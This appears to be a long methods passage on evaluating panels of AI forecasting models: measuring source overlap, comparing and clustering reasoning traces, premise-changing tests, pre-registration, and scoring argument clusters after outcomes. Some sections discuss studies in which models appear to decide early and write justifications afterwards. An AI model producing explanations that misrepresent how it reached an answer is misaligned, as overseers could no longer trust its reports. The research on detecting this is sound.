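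- If the last gap were far from 20.5, the effects of model and evidence would depend on each other. One model might believe an article that the other ignores. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt a source's mistake more readily when it matches an answer they already find plausible.

The second pattern could still come from a shared error, which only the outcomes can rule out. Both models may have learned the same false belief in training, or both sets of documents may rely on the same bad poll.

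### Should good sources be shared?

Someone could object that good forecasters ought to read the same sources. If a question depends on next month's unemployment rate, every model should look at the latest official figures. If only one model did, the panel's evidence would be more varied but its forecasts would be worse.

That's right, and sharing a good source is not a fault. The source still counts only once, however many models cite it.

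Models also don't all need to read the same pages to get good evidence. Of the search services in ForecastGym, Exa had the least overlap with Tavily, yet Gemini scored nearly the same with both (0.213 with Exa and 0.218 with Tavily). Different evidence can also be worse, as it was with Serper. When the models did much worse than the market, it was usually because they hadn't seen some public information, often information that another service had found. An AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of that gap to missed information as to misreading. It therefore makes sense to give every model on a panel the official source and let the models search separately for the rest.

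### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of shared sources counts web addresses. Suppose one model reads 10 pages, another reads 40, and 8 pages are the same. They read 42 different pages between them, so the shared fraction, called the Jaccard index, is 8/42, or 0.19. The index is low because the second model read many more pages, even though these included most of the first model's pages. Containment divides by the smaller set instead, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. In *Scoring With the Engine*, average containment was also very low, at 0.021, so different list lengths alone don't explain the small overlap between engines.

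These counts should cover everything the search returned. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in the models' answers came from search results the models didn't cite, so comparing citations can miss sources they share.

A better measure compares the original reports behind the articles. Suppose two models read 10 articles each and have no web address in common, but 8 of the first model's articles and 7 of the second's retell the same poll. The overlap in addresses is zero. The overlap in reports is the smaller of the two models' shares for each original report, added up over all reports. The poll's shares are 0.8 and 0.7, so if the models have no other report in common, the overlap is 0.7.

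Tracing articles to their origin takes work. ForecastGym merges near-identical texts, but this check may miss a press release that a journalist has thoroughly rewritten. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs AI graders to check first whether an answer relies on at least two sources and, in a separate later step, whether those sources are independent.

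### Whether the overlap helped or misled

Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can take the questions on which models agreed and sort them by how much the models' evidence overlapped. In the earlier case of two calibrated models that both forecast 70 percent, up to about 84 percent of the events should happen if the overlap was low, and about 70 percent if it was high. If only 55 percent of the high-overlap events happen, the shared sources probably misled both models. But obscure questions may have both high overlap and poor coverage, so assigning the evidence at random is safer than relying on whatever the models happened to find.

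Tao and colleagues gave Gemini the outcomes and had it judge which way each set of evidence had pointed. The four models' Brier scores were between 0.120 and 0.140 in the 310 cases where the evidence pointed towards the outcome, and between 0.387 and 0.449 in the 122 cases where it pointed the wrong way. Part of this gap is luck, since even sound evidence sometimes points the wrong way. But the market scored 0.313 in those 122 cases, so traders were less misled than the models. The models were all given the same search results from Tavily, and their forecasts moved closer together as the events approached, while the accuracy of their average barely changed.

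The false article shows why an average can hide the influence of a source. Suppose a worthless source moves every model's forecast from 50 to 70 percent on half the questions and from 50 to 30 percent on the other half. In each group, half of the events happen. The errors in the two groups cancel, so the average signed error is zero.

A researcher can find the mistake by averaging the errors in the direction the source moved the forecasts, taking forecast minus outcome where the source raised them and outcome minus forecast where it lowered them. This average is +20 points, and about 33 independent questions are enough to detect it. If the source had been as informative as the models assumed, 70 percent of the events would have happened where it raised the forecasts and 30 percent where it lowered them, and the average would be zero.

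## Comparing reasoning traces before the outcome is known

Comparing the sources two models read doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons, because models can draw different arguments from the same articles or make the same argument from different ones. Their reasoning traces may show this, but traces are hard to compare directly. One may be three pages long and another three sentences, and two models can express the same idea in different words.

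### Taking a trace apart

In this invented example, three models estimate on 1 October 2026 how likely a competition regulator is to approve the merger of two airlines by 31 March 2027. The regulator began a 24-week review on 15 September, so the review should end on 2 March. Models A and B forecast a 30 percent chance of approval, and Model C forecasts 70 percent. A researcher can make the models' reasoning traces comparable in four steps.

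1. Split each trace into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Label each claim as a base rate (how often such things happen), a causal mechanism (why it would happen), recent news, expert or market opinion, or deadline arithmetic (whether there is enough time).
3. Record whether the claim raises or lowers the forecast, and by how much. If the trace gives no numbers, "main reason" and "minor reason" have to do.
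4. Find the claim that carries the forecast, meaning the one whose removal would change the forecast most.

| Type of claim | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12 of 40 similar mergers won approval this quickly: start at 30% | The regulator approves three in four such mergers in the end: start at 75% | The regulator approves three in four such mergers in the end: start at 75% |
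| Causal mechanism | None | The airlines share many routes, so the regulator will pause the review to ask for documents | None |
| Deadline arithmetic | None | The usual six-week pause moves the end of the review to 13 April, which is too late: −45 points | The review ends four weeks before the deadline: no change |
| Recent news | A rival airline has objected: −5 points | None | A rival airline has objected: −5 points |
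| Expert opinion | Analysts expect approval: +5 points | None | None |
| Forecast | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Models A and B give the same forecast for different reasons. A's forecast depends on the 12 mergers out of 40, and B's depends on the pause. The forecasts from B and C are 40 points apart, although both start from the same base rate and use the same calendar. The main difference between them is the pause, which is missing from C's trace. To catch such omissions, the researcher can list every claim that appears in any trace and mark it as accepted, rejected or missing in each one.

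Different arguments aren't always separate evidence. Many of the 28 mergers that took too long in Model A's base rate may have done so because the regulator paused the review. A's 30 percent would then already include the risk that B worked out separately, so combining the two forecasts into one well below 30 percent would be a mistake.

The fourth step takes the most judgement. Zhang and Stadie had a similar problem in identifying which forecasts relied on their false news article. They asked an AI judge whether a forecast's explanation used the reported event, its figures or its consequences as a reason for its conclusion. If the forecast rested on other evidence, the answer was no. The same instruction would work for any single claim.

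The forecast at the end of a trace doesn't always follow from the reasoning before it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on Prophet Arena, used an AI judge to score how well the two matched, along with four other qualities. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same score for extracting evidence, but their scores differed by 0.95 for combining it and by 0.30 for matching the forecast to the reasoning. So models that extract evidence equally well may still reason from it in different ways.

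### Grouping traces by their wording

Nobody can read thousands of traces closely, so researchers try to automate the comparison. A common method uses sentence embeddings, which turn each sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups sentences or whole traces with similar numbers.

The weakness is that traces can share wording without sharing reasoning. Models B and C both mention three approvals in four, a 24-week review and a date in March, so a program could easily group them together and leave out Model A, even though B agrees with A and reaches the opposite conclusion from C.

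Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning How to Cube* that such groups can be weak. They trained a small language model to help solve hard logic problems by choosing a variable on which to split each problem into two easier ones. The model explained each choice in one to three sentences. The researchers represented 2,000 of these explanations by their words and word pairs, without embeddings, and tried every number of groups from three to ten.

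The silhouette score measures how well groups of traces separate. It compares each trace's average distance to the other traces in its group with its average distance to the traces in the nearest other group.

Silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The best average score was 0.088, so a typical trace was only about 9 percent closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The groups mostly reflected vocabulary, with phrases such as "clause frequency" in one and "setting true" in another.

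A study from the previous year seems more encouraging. In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve 1,000 school mathematics problems and clustered every sentence of the solutions by its embedding. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters, which the paper calls reasoning modes. Some names describe a kind of reasoning, such as "substituting and simplifying equations". Others, such as "calculating current ages and differences", may only describe the problem's topic.

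The two results are compatible. Single sentences are easier to group than whole traces, which often contain several arguments, and embeddings capture synonyms that word counts miss. But Parupudi reports no measure of how well the groups separate, and nobody checked the names that GPT-4o-mini gave them. All of Erata and colleagues' traces came from one model doing one narrow task, so there may have been few different strategies to find. Neither study is about forecasting, so neither can show how well clustering would work on forecasts.

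Researchers can also group sentences by their function in the argument rather than by topic. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini names each group of sentences by its function in the reasoning. This approach can hide differences in content. Model A's "12 of 40" and Model B's "three in four" have the same function because both are base rates, but the first leads to a forecast of 30 percent and the second to 75 percent.

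### Letting a model assign the labels

Another method is to have an AI model assign categories from a fixed list. A few studies have done this with forecasts or similar estimates.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) covers 1,456 explanations of football forecasts from seven models, made 24 hours before each match. Each explanation received two separate sets of labels, one from a keyword list and one from an AI model, GLM-5.2. The categories included betting odds, recent form, injuries, tactics and unsupported general claims. According to the paper, a label shows only that an explanation mentions a topic. An explanation that reads "the odds favour Spain, but I give them little weight" would still get the label for odds.

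*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares human experts' risk estimates with those of panels of AI models. GPT-5.5 sorted 1,862 explanations from both groups into twelve reasoning patterns for $11.81, or about 0.6 cents each. The paper examines two cases in which the panels disagreed sharply about the size of a risk. The explanations showed why they disagreed in one case but not in the other.

Erata and colleagues checked how reliable such labels are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 388 of their traces by main strategy, and two human experts independently labelled 50 of them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 between Claude and one expert, 0.48 between Claude and the other, and only 0.37 between the two experts.

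So the AI did about as well as a person, but the experts' low agreement suggests that the categories were unclear. Many traces combined several strategies, which makes it hard to pick a main one. Claude's instructions also contained five examples on which two human annotators had agreed. If those came from the same 50 traces, the figures for Claude are slightly too high.

Small details of the instructions can determine the result. When several strategies could apply, Claude had to pick the one the trace mentioned first. Forecasts often begin with a base rate, so under that rule Claude would label the traces from Models A, B and C all as base-rate arguments. This would hide the pause, the most important difference between them.

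### Drawing the argument as a graph

Unlike a list of labels, an argument graph also shows how the claims depend on one another. Each claim is a point, and arrows show which claims support or attack others. In Model B's graph, the shared routes support the pause, and the pause supports the missed deadline. If someone shows that the regulator won't pause the review, the 45-point reduction disappears.

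*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes such graphs for groups of people or AI systems. One participant proposes a change to the current forecast, and the others argue about it and vote on the arguments. The framework blocks any forecast that is inconsistent with the forecaster's own arguments and votes. For example, it could stop someone from raising a forecast after accepting only arguments against the event happening.

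It is harder to draw a graph from an existing trace. Traces often aren't explicit about which claim depends on which, so whoever draws the arrows has to guess, and a neat graph can make a muddled trace look logical. Two graphs can also have the same shape but entirely different content.

The easiest way to study agreement may be to take the claims that have two forecasts and check whether those forecasts match. The best evidence for this approach comes from a study of essays.

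### How often models make the same argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI essays on the same public debates. The human essays came from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Five models from different companies answered the same questions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and rated each pair of arguments within a debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different.

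Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs themselves. Their kappa was 0.61 on the four ratings and 0.80 when they only had to say whether the overlap was substantial. On that simpler question, Gemini agreed with each of them 93 percent of the time. This agreement is much higher than the agreement on solver strategies, probably because judging whether two arguments are alike is easier than choosing the right category for each.

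In the newspaper debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility, and two of the nine human writers said something similar. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the humans' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'.

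Uniqueness depends on the size of the group, since an argument is more likely to have a match among nine essays than among five. The paper therefore calculates the chance that an argument would have no match in a random sample of fixed size. If d of the other arguments in a group of n match it, the chance in a sample of m is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. For an argument that two of eight other writers share, the chance of looking unique in a sample of five is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21 percent. Anyone who compares five AI forecasters with twenty human ones needs the same correction.

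The study's design partly explains the gap between people and models. Each model wrote several essays, but the researchers used one representative argument per model, which removes its more unusual answers, while the human writers appeared as individuals. Editors who invite several people to a debate also presumably look for different views.

When models were told to make their essays as different as possible, 45 to 82 percent of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still found only about half of the distinct human arguments, and many of its new ones had no human counterpart. Asking forecasters for more arguments may likewise add variety without turning up the argument they all missed.

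These are opinion essays on questions that no later event will settle, so the percentages don't apply to forecasts. A good forecaster may have little choice of argument if one fact decides the question. Still, if models from different companies usually make the same argument, five of them doing so on a particular question is little evidence that the argument is strong.

Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, and all six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. This is a reason not to let an AI judge pick the best argument, because a judge with that preference would reward a panel for agreeing.

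### Systems that already compare traces

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that compares traces to improve its forecasts. Ten agents research a question separately. Another AI agent, the supervisor, then reads their traces and looks for disagreements, such as over the right base rate. It searches for information to settle them, then produces a new forecast and states its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If that confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise it keeps the average of the ten agents' forecasts.

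| Method of combining ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that can't search | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |

When the supervisor read the traces without searching, it did worse than a simple average of the forecasts. The report attributes this to the supervisor's tendency to give too much weight to outliers. With search, the supervisor beat the average by only 0.0015. The report gives two scores for a single uncombined forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by more than that gain. An average of ten forecasts is less noisy than a single one, but the supervisor's advantage could still be luck.

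Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests, and it did worse than a plain average. His version passed on the traces but not the agents' probabilities, and he doesn't mention a rule for discarding uncertain changes. Either difference could explain the result.

This kind of supervisor can't find a mistake that all ten agents make. If every trace assumes that the regulator never pauses a review, the supervisor has no disagreement to investigate. To find shared bias, someone would have to instruct it to list the claims that every trace relies on and none has checked, then search for evidence against them.

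Murphy's own system makes traces easier to compare by having the model keep a structured record, which it updates after each search for up to ten steps. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. If the probability falls from 70 to 35 percent after one search, a researcher can see which document probably caused the change without interpreting a long text.

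Keeping the record also changes the forecasts. On market questions, it raised the Brier Index by 5.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 4.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, but it made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. It also narrowed the typical spread between repeated runs on the same market question, from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, but the spread rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The prompt included the market price, so the Gemini runs may have agreed more because they stayed closer to it. A study that compares panels should therefore require the record from every model or from none.

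### Whether the answer came first

All these methods assume that a trace at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might instead produce a forecast of 30 percent immediately and then write a plausible argument for it. Labels and clusters would then describe the arguments models write for their forecasts, and two models that reached a forecast for the same reason could end up in different groups.

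*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. Its experiments cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer at some point in only 32 percent of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

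How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks. Leaving out changes that soon reversed, it changed in about 1 percent of cases when the model had to choose a software tool, in a third of multiple-choice questions, and in more than three quarters of problems with a numerical answer, which were mostly mathematics. The study didn't test forecasts or any of the largest models. A probability can drift from 40 to 30 percent in small steps, so a test on forecasts would have to record the size of each change.

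Training can even teach a model to justify a choice after the fact. For part of their training data, Erata and colleagues gave a larger model a choice that a search program had already made and asked it to argue as though the choice were its own. The small model then learned from these explanations. The reason it gave most often was that a variable appeared in many parts of the problem. Its choice was among the most frequent tenth of variables in 79 percent of cases, but so were 74 percent of random choices, because many variables tied for first place. So the stated reason hardly explained the choice, even though it was usually true.

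An explanation can still be true when the answer came early. A doctor may recognize measles at a glance and then correctly name the rash as the reason. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which introduced the method of cutting traces short, also notes that reasoning can describe a decision correctly or incorrectly whether it comes before or after the decision.

### Changing a premise to see whether the forecast moves

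A better test is to change a fact the trace relies on and ask the model again. If Model B's forecast depends on the pause, it should rise when the background text says the law forbids pauses. Suppose a researcher gives all three models the same background text and changes one fact at a time in fresh sessions. The numbers are again invented.

| Change to the background text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
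|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| The law forbids pauses | 33% | 72% | 71% |
| 28 of 40 similar mergers won approval this quickly, instead of 12 | 66% | 35% | 72% |

The results confirm that A and B reached the same forecast for different reasons. If A's forecast had also risen to 72 percent when the law forbade pauses, it too would have depended on the pause, even though A's trace never mentions one. This comparison doesn't depend on how the models word their arguments, so it avoids the main weakness of clustering.

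Several research groups use versions of this test. *Position* (2026) describes building the altered prompt from the factors presented as decisive in the trace. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the test to forecasting by removing real evidence or adding misleading evidence. It measures how far the stated probability moves and tracks the output of a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer is correct. If the forecast moves a lot, a trace that reflects the model's actual reasoning should change visibly too.

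A researcher can also change the trace and leave the question alone. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithful reasoning with a test of this kind, which replaces a reasoning step with one that doesn't fit the question and checks whether the answer follows the new step. For Model B, the researcher would replace "the regulator will pause the review" with "the regulator will not pause the review" and let the model finish from there.

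The forecast must move by more than it would by chance. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that when a forecasting system built on a small Qwen model ran twice without any change, its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12 percent of them flipped. If the differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 7.5 points, so a single pair of runs must differ by about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Averaging four runs of each version halves this threshold to between 7 and 8 points. The study also adds neutral articles as a control, because any added article on the subject may move a forecast.

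A forecast that doesn't change is harder to interpret. If the researcher deletes the sentence about pauses, Model B may still use stored knowledge that regulators often pause reviews. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) avoids this by training the model to unlearn the content of a step. This changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did, so tests that only edit the text may make traces look less faithful than they are. Reversing a premise is usually more informative than deleting it, although a model may disregard a reversal that contradicts well-known facts.

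Even a clear result shows only that the premise matters, since other influences, such as a market price, may never appear in the trace.

### Fixing the groups in advance

Researchers have to finish labeling and grouping before the questions resolve, because hindsight can affect the grouping too. If the regulator misses the deadline, Models A and B will both seem to have predicted a delay, and researchers will be tempted to group them together.

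Trying several ways of grouping the traces also makes it more likely that a link between arguments and outcomes will appear by chance. An analyst can choose how many groups to use, whether to count minor reasons, and whether to merge similar categories. If 20 independent groupings each have a 5 percent chance of producing a false link, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real groupings of the same traces overlap, so the risk is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

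An AI labeller that works after the event may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a search, which can influence which claim it labels as decisive. To guard against this, *LLM-SoccerArena* chooses the categories in advance and hides the outcomes and the forecasters' names and accuracy from the labelling model. It also saves the labeller's original answers, because the same model may give different ones if run again, even at its least random setting.

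A complete record contains the traces, the list of claims, the labels and groups, the instructions and the exact version of the labelling model. It also needs a rule for arguments that fit no existing group, such as putting them under "other". The researcher can then publish a time-stamped hash of these files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The researcher also has to run any premise-changing tests before the question resolves, since a model that can search may otherwise find the result.

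Researchers will still find mistakes in the groups later, and they can correct them. But they should use the corrected groups only for new questions, and still test the original groups against the outcomes of the earlier questions.

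## Scoring the arguments after the outcome

Once the questions have resolved, a researcher can score arguments as well as models. The researcher groups traces with the same main argument into an argument cluster and keeps a separate record for each cluster. In the airline example, one cluster contains every trace in which any model predicts that a pause in the regulator's review will cause a delay. The researcher collects such traces across many mergers and checks whether approvals were as rare as the forecasts implied.

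Each question should count only once in a cluster's record. If five models use the pause argument for the same 60 mergers, there are 300 forecasts but only 60 outcomes. Murphy has a similar problem with questions that have several resolution dates. His tests contain 791 outcomes from 355 distinct questions, so for some comparisons he calculates the margin of error by resampling whole questions.

Extra forecasters can't make up for a lack of questions. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of AI assistants. One assistant was told to forecast well, and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent compared with a weaker assistant. Without one unusual question, the improvements were 41 percent for the assistant told to forecast well and 29 percent for the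 one told to be overconfident.

### Four combinations of forecast and argument

For any two evaluators, a question falls into one of four cells.

| | Same main argument | Different main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts agree | The argument may be a shared insight or a shared mistake | The arguments may support each other, if they rest on separate evidence |
| Forecasts differ | The evaluators give the argument different weight, and outcomes show which weight fits better | The arguments compete, and outcomes show which one forecasts better |

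Suppose two evaluators both forecast about 80 percent on 400 questions. On 200 of these they give the same main argument, and 136 of the events happen (68 percent). On the other 200 their arguments differ, and 172 of the events happen (86 percent). The gap is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. If the questions are independent, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

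The researcher has to compare each frequency with the forecast to see what the gap means. The forecasts were 12 points too high when the evaluators shared an argument, which suggests a shared bias, and 6 points too low when their arguments differed. If two calibrated forecasters each start from 50 percent and reach 80 percent on entirely separate evidence, 94 percent of the events should happen, so the observed 86 percent suggests that the evaluators' evidence was partly separate.

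Frequencies of 76 and 94 percent would also produce an 18-point gap, but the shared argument could still be sound, because with 200 questions, 76 percent is within the range expected by chance for a forecast of 80. In that case, the gap would exist because the evaluators had more information between them when their arguments differed.

The problem would be hard to see without dividing the results by argument. Over all 400 questions, 77 percent of the events happened, which is close enough to 80 percent that the evaluators would look well calibrated.

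The gap could also be in the opposite direction. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) samples eight answers to each medical question and examines the cases where all eight agree. Its hypothesis is that the explanations will match if the answer rests on knowledge, because they can all describe the same mechanism, and diverge if the answer is a shared error, because each justification has to be invented separately. Forecasts are somewhat different, since several separate causes can make the same event likely. But two evaluators that guess 80 percent and then look for reasons may well find different ones, so a researcher should test for a gap in either direction.

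### What else could produce the gap

Some questions have one obvious story. If a minister is caught up in a scandal, for example, every evaluator may argue that the scandal will force a resignation. When such questions are also harder to forecast, the shared argument will have a poor record even if it isn't to blame. The 400 questions could divide like this:

| Events that happened | Same argument | Different arguments |
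|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 99 of 160 (62%) | 25 of 40 (62%) |
| Easy questions | 37 of 40 (92%) | 147 of 160 (92%) |
| All questions | 136 of 200 (68%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

In this case, the evaluators are overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones, whether or not they share an argument. The same-argument group does worse overall only because most of its questions are hard. In Murphy's tests, differences in difficulty account for 62 percent of the variation in performance.

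A question's topic can have the same effect as its difficulty. The table would look the same if the evaluators were overconfident about technology, too cautious about sport, and more likely to share arguments on technology than on sport.

Questions with the same story may also depend on the same event. If the 80 percent forecasts were sound, about 160 of the 200 same-argument events should have happened, but only 136 did. A single unexpected ceasefire that changed 24 answers from yes to no would explain the whole shortfall.

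Weaker links between questions still make the gap less certain. Suppose the 200 questions form 20 groups of ten, and surprises within a group correlate at 0.3. By the earlier formula, the 200 questions provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap rises from 4 to almost 7 points. An 18-point gap would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

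### Making the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is matching, in which the researcher compares same-argument questions with different-argument questions that have the same topic, a similar deadline and a similar human crowd forecast. All three measures must come from before the outcome, because the comparison would be circular if the researcher called a question hard because the models got it wrong.

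Matching works well in the invented table. Comparing the columns within each row and averaging the two differences gives a gap of about zero. The standard error is about 5 points, so a real effect of 18 points would still have been easy to detect after matching.

Another remedy is a multilevel model, which estimates an adjustment for each question. Schoenegger and colleagues used one in their study of 37 prompts, with adjustments for questions and for AI models. For argument clusters, the equation could be

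Squared error = average + cluster effect + question effect + model effect + noise

Scoring arguments after the outcome is most useful when different arguments lead to different forecasts on the same question. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, traces that rely on base rates forecast 40 percent and traces that rely on recent news forecast 70 percent. If 45 of the events happen, the base-rate traces have a Brier score of 0.25 and the news traces 0.31. The difference of 0.06 is about twice its standard error, and it can't be due to one group having easier questions, because both groups forecast the same ones.

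Question effects can't solve the problem in the 400-question example, though. When two evaluators both forecast 80 percent on a question, they get the same score whatever happens. Whether they share an argument also varies only from question to question, so the model can't separate its effect from the question's difficulty without further information. Comparing questions where the evaluators share an argument with questions where they don't therefore requires matching.

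Murphy's results show how much it can matter to compare systems on the same questions. On market questions, his system had a Brier Index of 83.8 and Grok 4.20 had 79.5, a difference of 4.3 points. But Grok had entered only one of the two rounds, and on the questions both had answered, the difference was 1.9 points.

A researcher who discovers a cluster with a bad record should test it on questions that played no part in the discovery, such as those that resolve over the next six months. Questions that depend on the same event must all be used for discovery or all for testing. Otherwise, a ceasefire that made the argument look bad during discovery will do so again in the test.

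Naming only a few argument clusters in advance also helps. *LLM-SoccerArena* compares seven models, or 21 pairs, and none of the differences in accuracy remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large) by 21. The result was 0.055 for GPT and Mistral, so the original value was about 0.003. If that had been the only planned comparison, it would have easily passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Naming three argument clusters instead of twelve would reduce the number of pairs from 66 to three.

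Parupudi scored clusters by their outcomes on school mathematics, but found the clusters afterwards. Each cluster's score was the share of its sentences that came from solutions with the right final answer. Some clusters scored 100 percent, and one about combinations of toppings scored zero, but it had only 11 sentences. If they all came from one problem, the zero reflects a single failure, and the model failed on 15 percent of all problems. The clusters are also numbered up to at least 172, so chance alone could make as many as eight or nine look significant.

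### Right for the wrong reason

A forecast can come true even though its argument was wrong. Model B expected the airline merger to miss its deadline because the regulator would pause the review. If a rival's lawsuit delays the merger instead, the outcome will count in favour of the pause argument, although there was no pause. Correct reasoning can also be scored as wrong because the conclusion was wrong. Parupudi counted every sentence in a wrong solution as a failure, including the correct ones.

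The remedy is to turn the premise into a question with its own resolution date. Suppose the evaluators give an 80 percent chance that parliament will pass a bill by June, mainly because they expect the bill to reach a vote by March. The researcher asks for three more forecasts:

- the chance that the bill reaches a vote by March (90 percent)
- the chance that it passes by June if it does (85 percent)
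- the chance that it passes by June if it doesn't (35 percent)

Together these probabilities imply 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, so the premise fits the original forecast. If they had implied 0.60, the stated argument would not have explained that forecast.

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their revising model, it still removed 85 percent of the squared inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite, but accuracy improved only slightly. The premise also has to be checked against an outcome.

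Suppose each of the 200 same-argument questions has a premise like this, with the same three probabilities. The table shows the outcomes and, in parentheses, the numbers the forecasts implied.

| | Event happened | Event didn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise came true | 112 (153) | 20 (27) | 132 (180) |
| Premise failed | 24 (7) | 44 (13) | 68 (20) |
| Total | 136 (160) | 64 (40) | 200 |

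The premises came true 132 times, not the 180 the evaluators expected. The evaluators correctly estimated that the event would follow 85 percent of the time when its premise came true and would happen 35 percent of the time when it didn't. They were right about how much a vote matters but overestimated how often votes take place on time, which explains their entire 12-point error. In 24 cases, the event happened without the premise, so the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent but its main argument was wrong.

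If the premises had come true 180 times and fewer events had followed, the mistake would have been in the step from premise to conclusion. The premise resolves in March, so the researcher can also check this part of the reasoning three months before the main question closes.

The researcher should record the main forecast first and ask about the premise in a separate session, because the extra questions could change the forecast. Every evaluator should answer the extra questions, including those that never mentioned a vote. If the evaluators that didn't mention the vote also give it a 90 percent chance, they hold the same belief as the others, and the comparison of traces missed it.

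The rules for scoring premises need as much care as those for the main question. If a premise predicts a vote, for example, the rules need to specify whether a committee vote counts. Premises about numbers and dates also need a margin of error. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, accepts a single number if it is within 10 percent of the result but requires a time frame to match exactly. Under that rule, a vote on 2 April would count against an evaluator that expected it in March, even though the argument was nearly right.

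Some premises can't have a resolution date. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Later events can settle many factual premises. But even if a bill reaches a vote in March and passes in June, that doesn't prove the causal premise that the early vote made it pass.

### When people looked for the deciding question

Forecasting researchers have long broken large questions into smaller ones. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that tournament questions have to be "micro" to have clear answers, so he proposed using clusters of them to address larger issues. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* similarly recommends groups of questions that give early signs of which future is coming.

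The closest precedent for testing the premises behind a disagreement is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, published in 2024. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters.

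For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the method as asking people many conditional questions about the same final event and comparing which conditions matter most to each person.

The two sides' forecasts hardly changed. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk, which was unrelated to the debate.

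One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find before 2030 that a system had dangerous abilities to act on its own. The institute expected the answer to narrow the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

The answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts without bringing them closer on average. The institute illustrates useful cruxes with a worried participant at 25 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent. Suppose both give another event a 20 percent chance. If it happens, the worried participant moves to 6.2 percent and the sceptic to 3.4, which leaves a gap of 2.8 points. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7 and 0.4 percent, and the gap is 29.3 points. The average gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as before.

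A question can reduce the expected gap between two sides' forecasts only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. If both give the crux the same probability, the rules of probability imply that the expected gap stays the same, or grows if an answer would reverse which side has the higher forecast. When argument clusters disagree, the most useful premises to test are therefore those to which the clusters give different probabilities.

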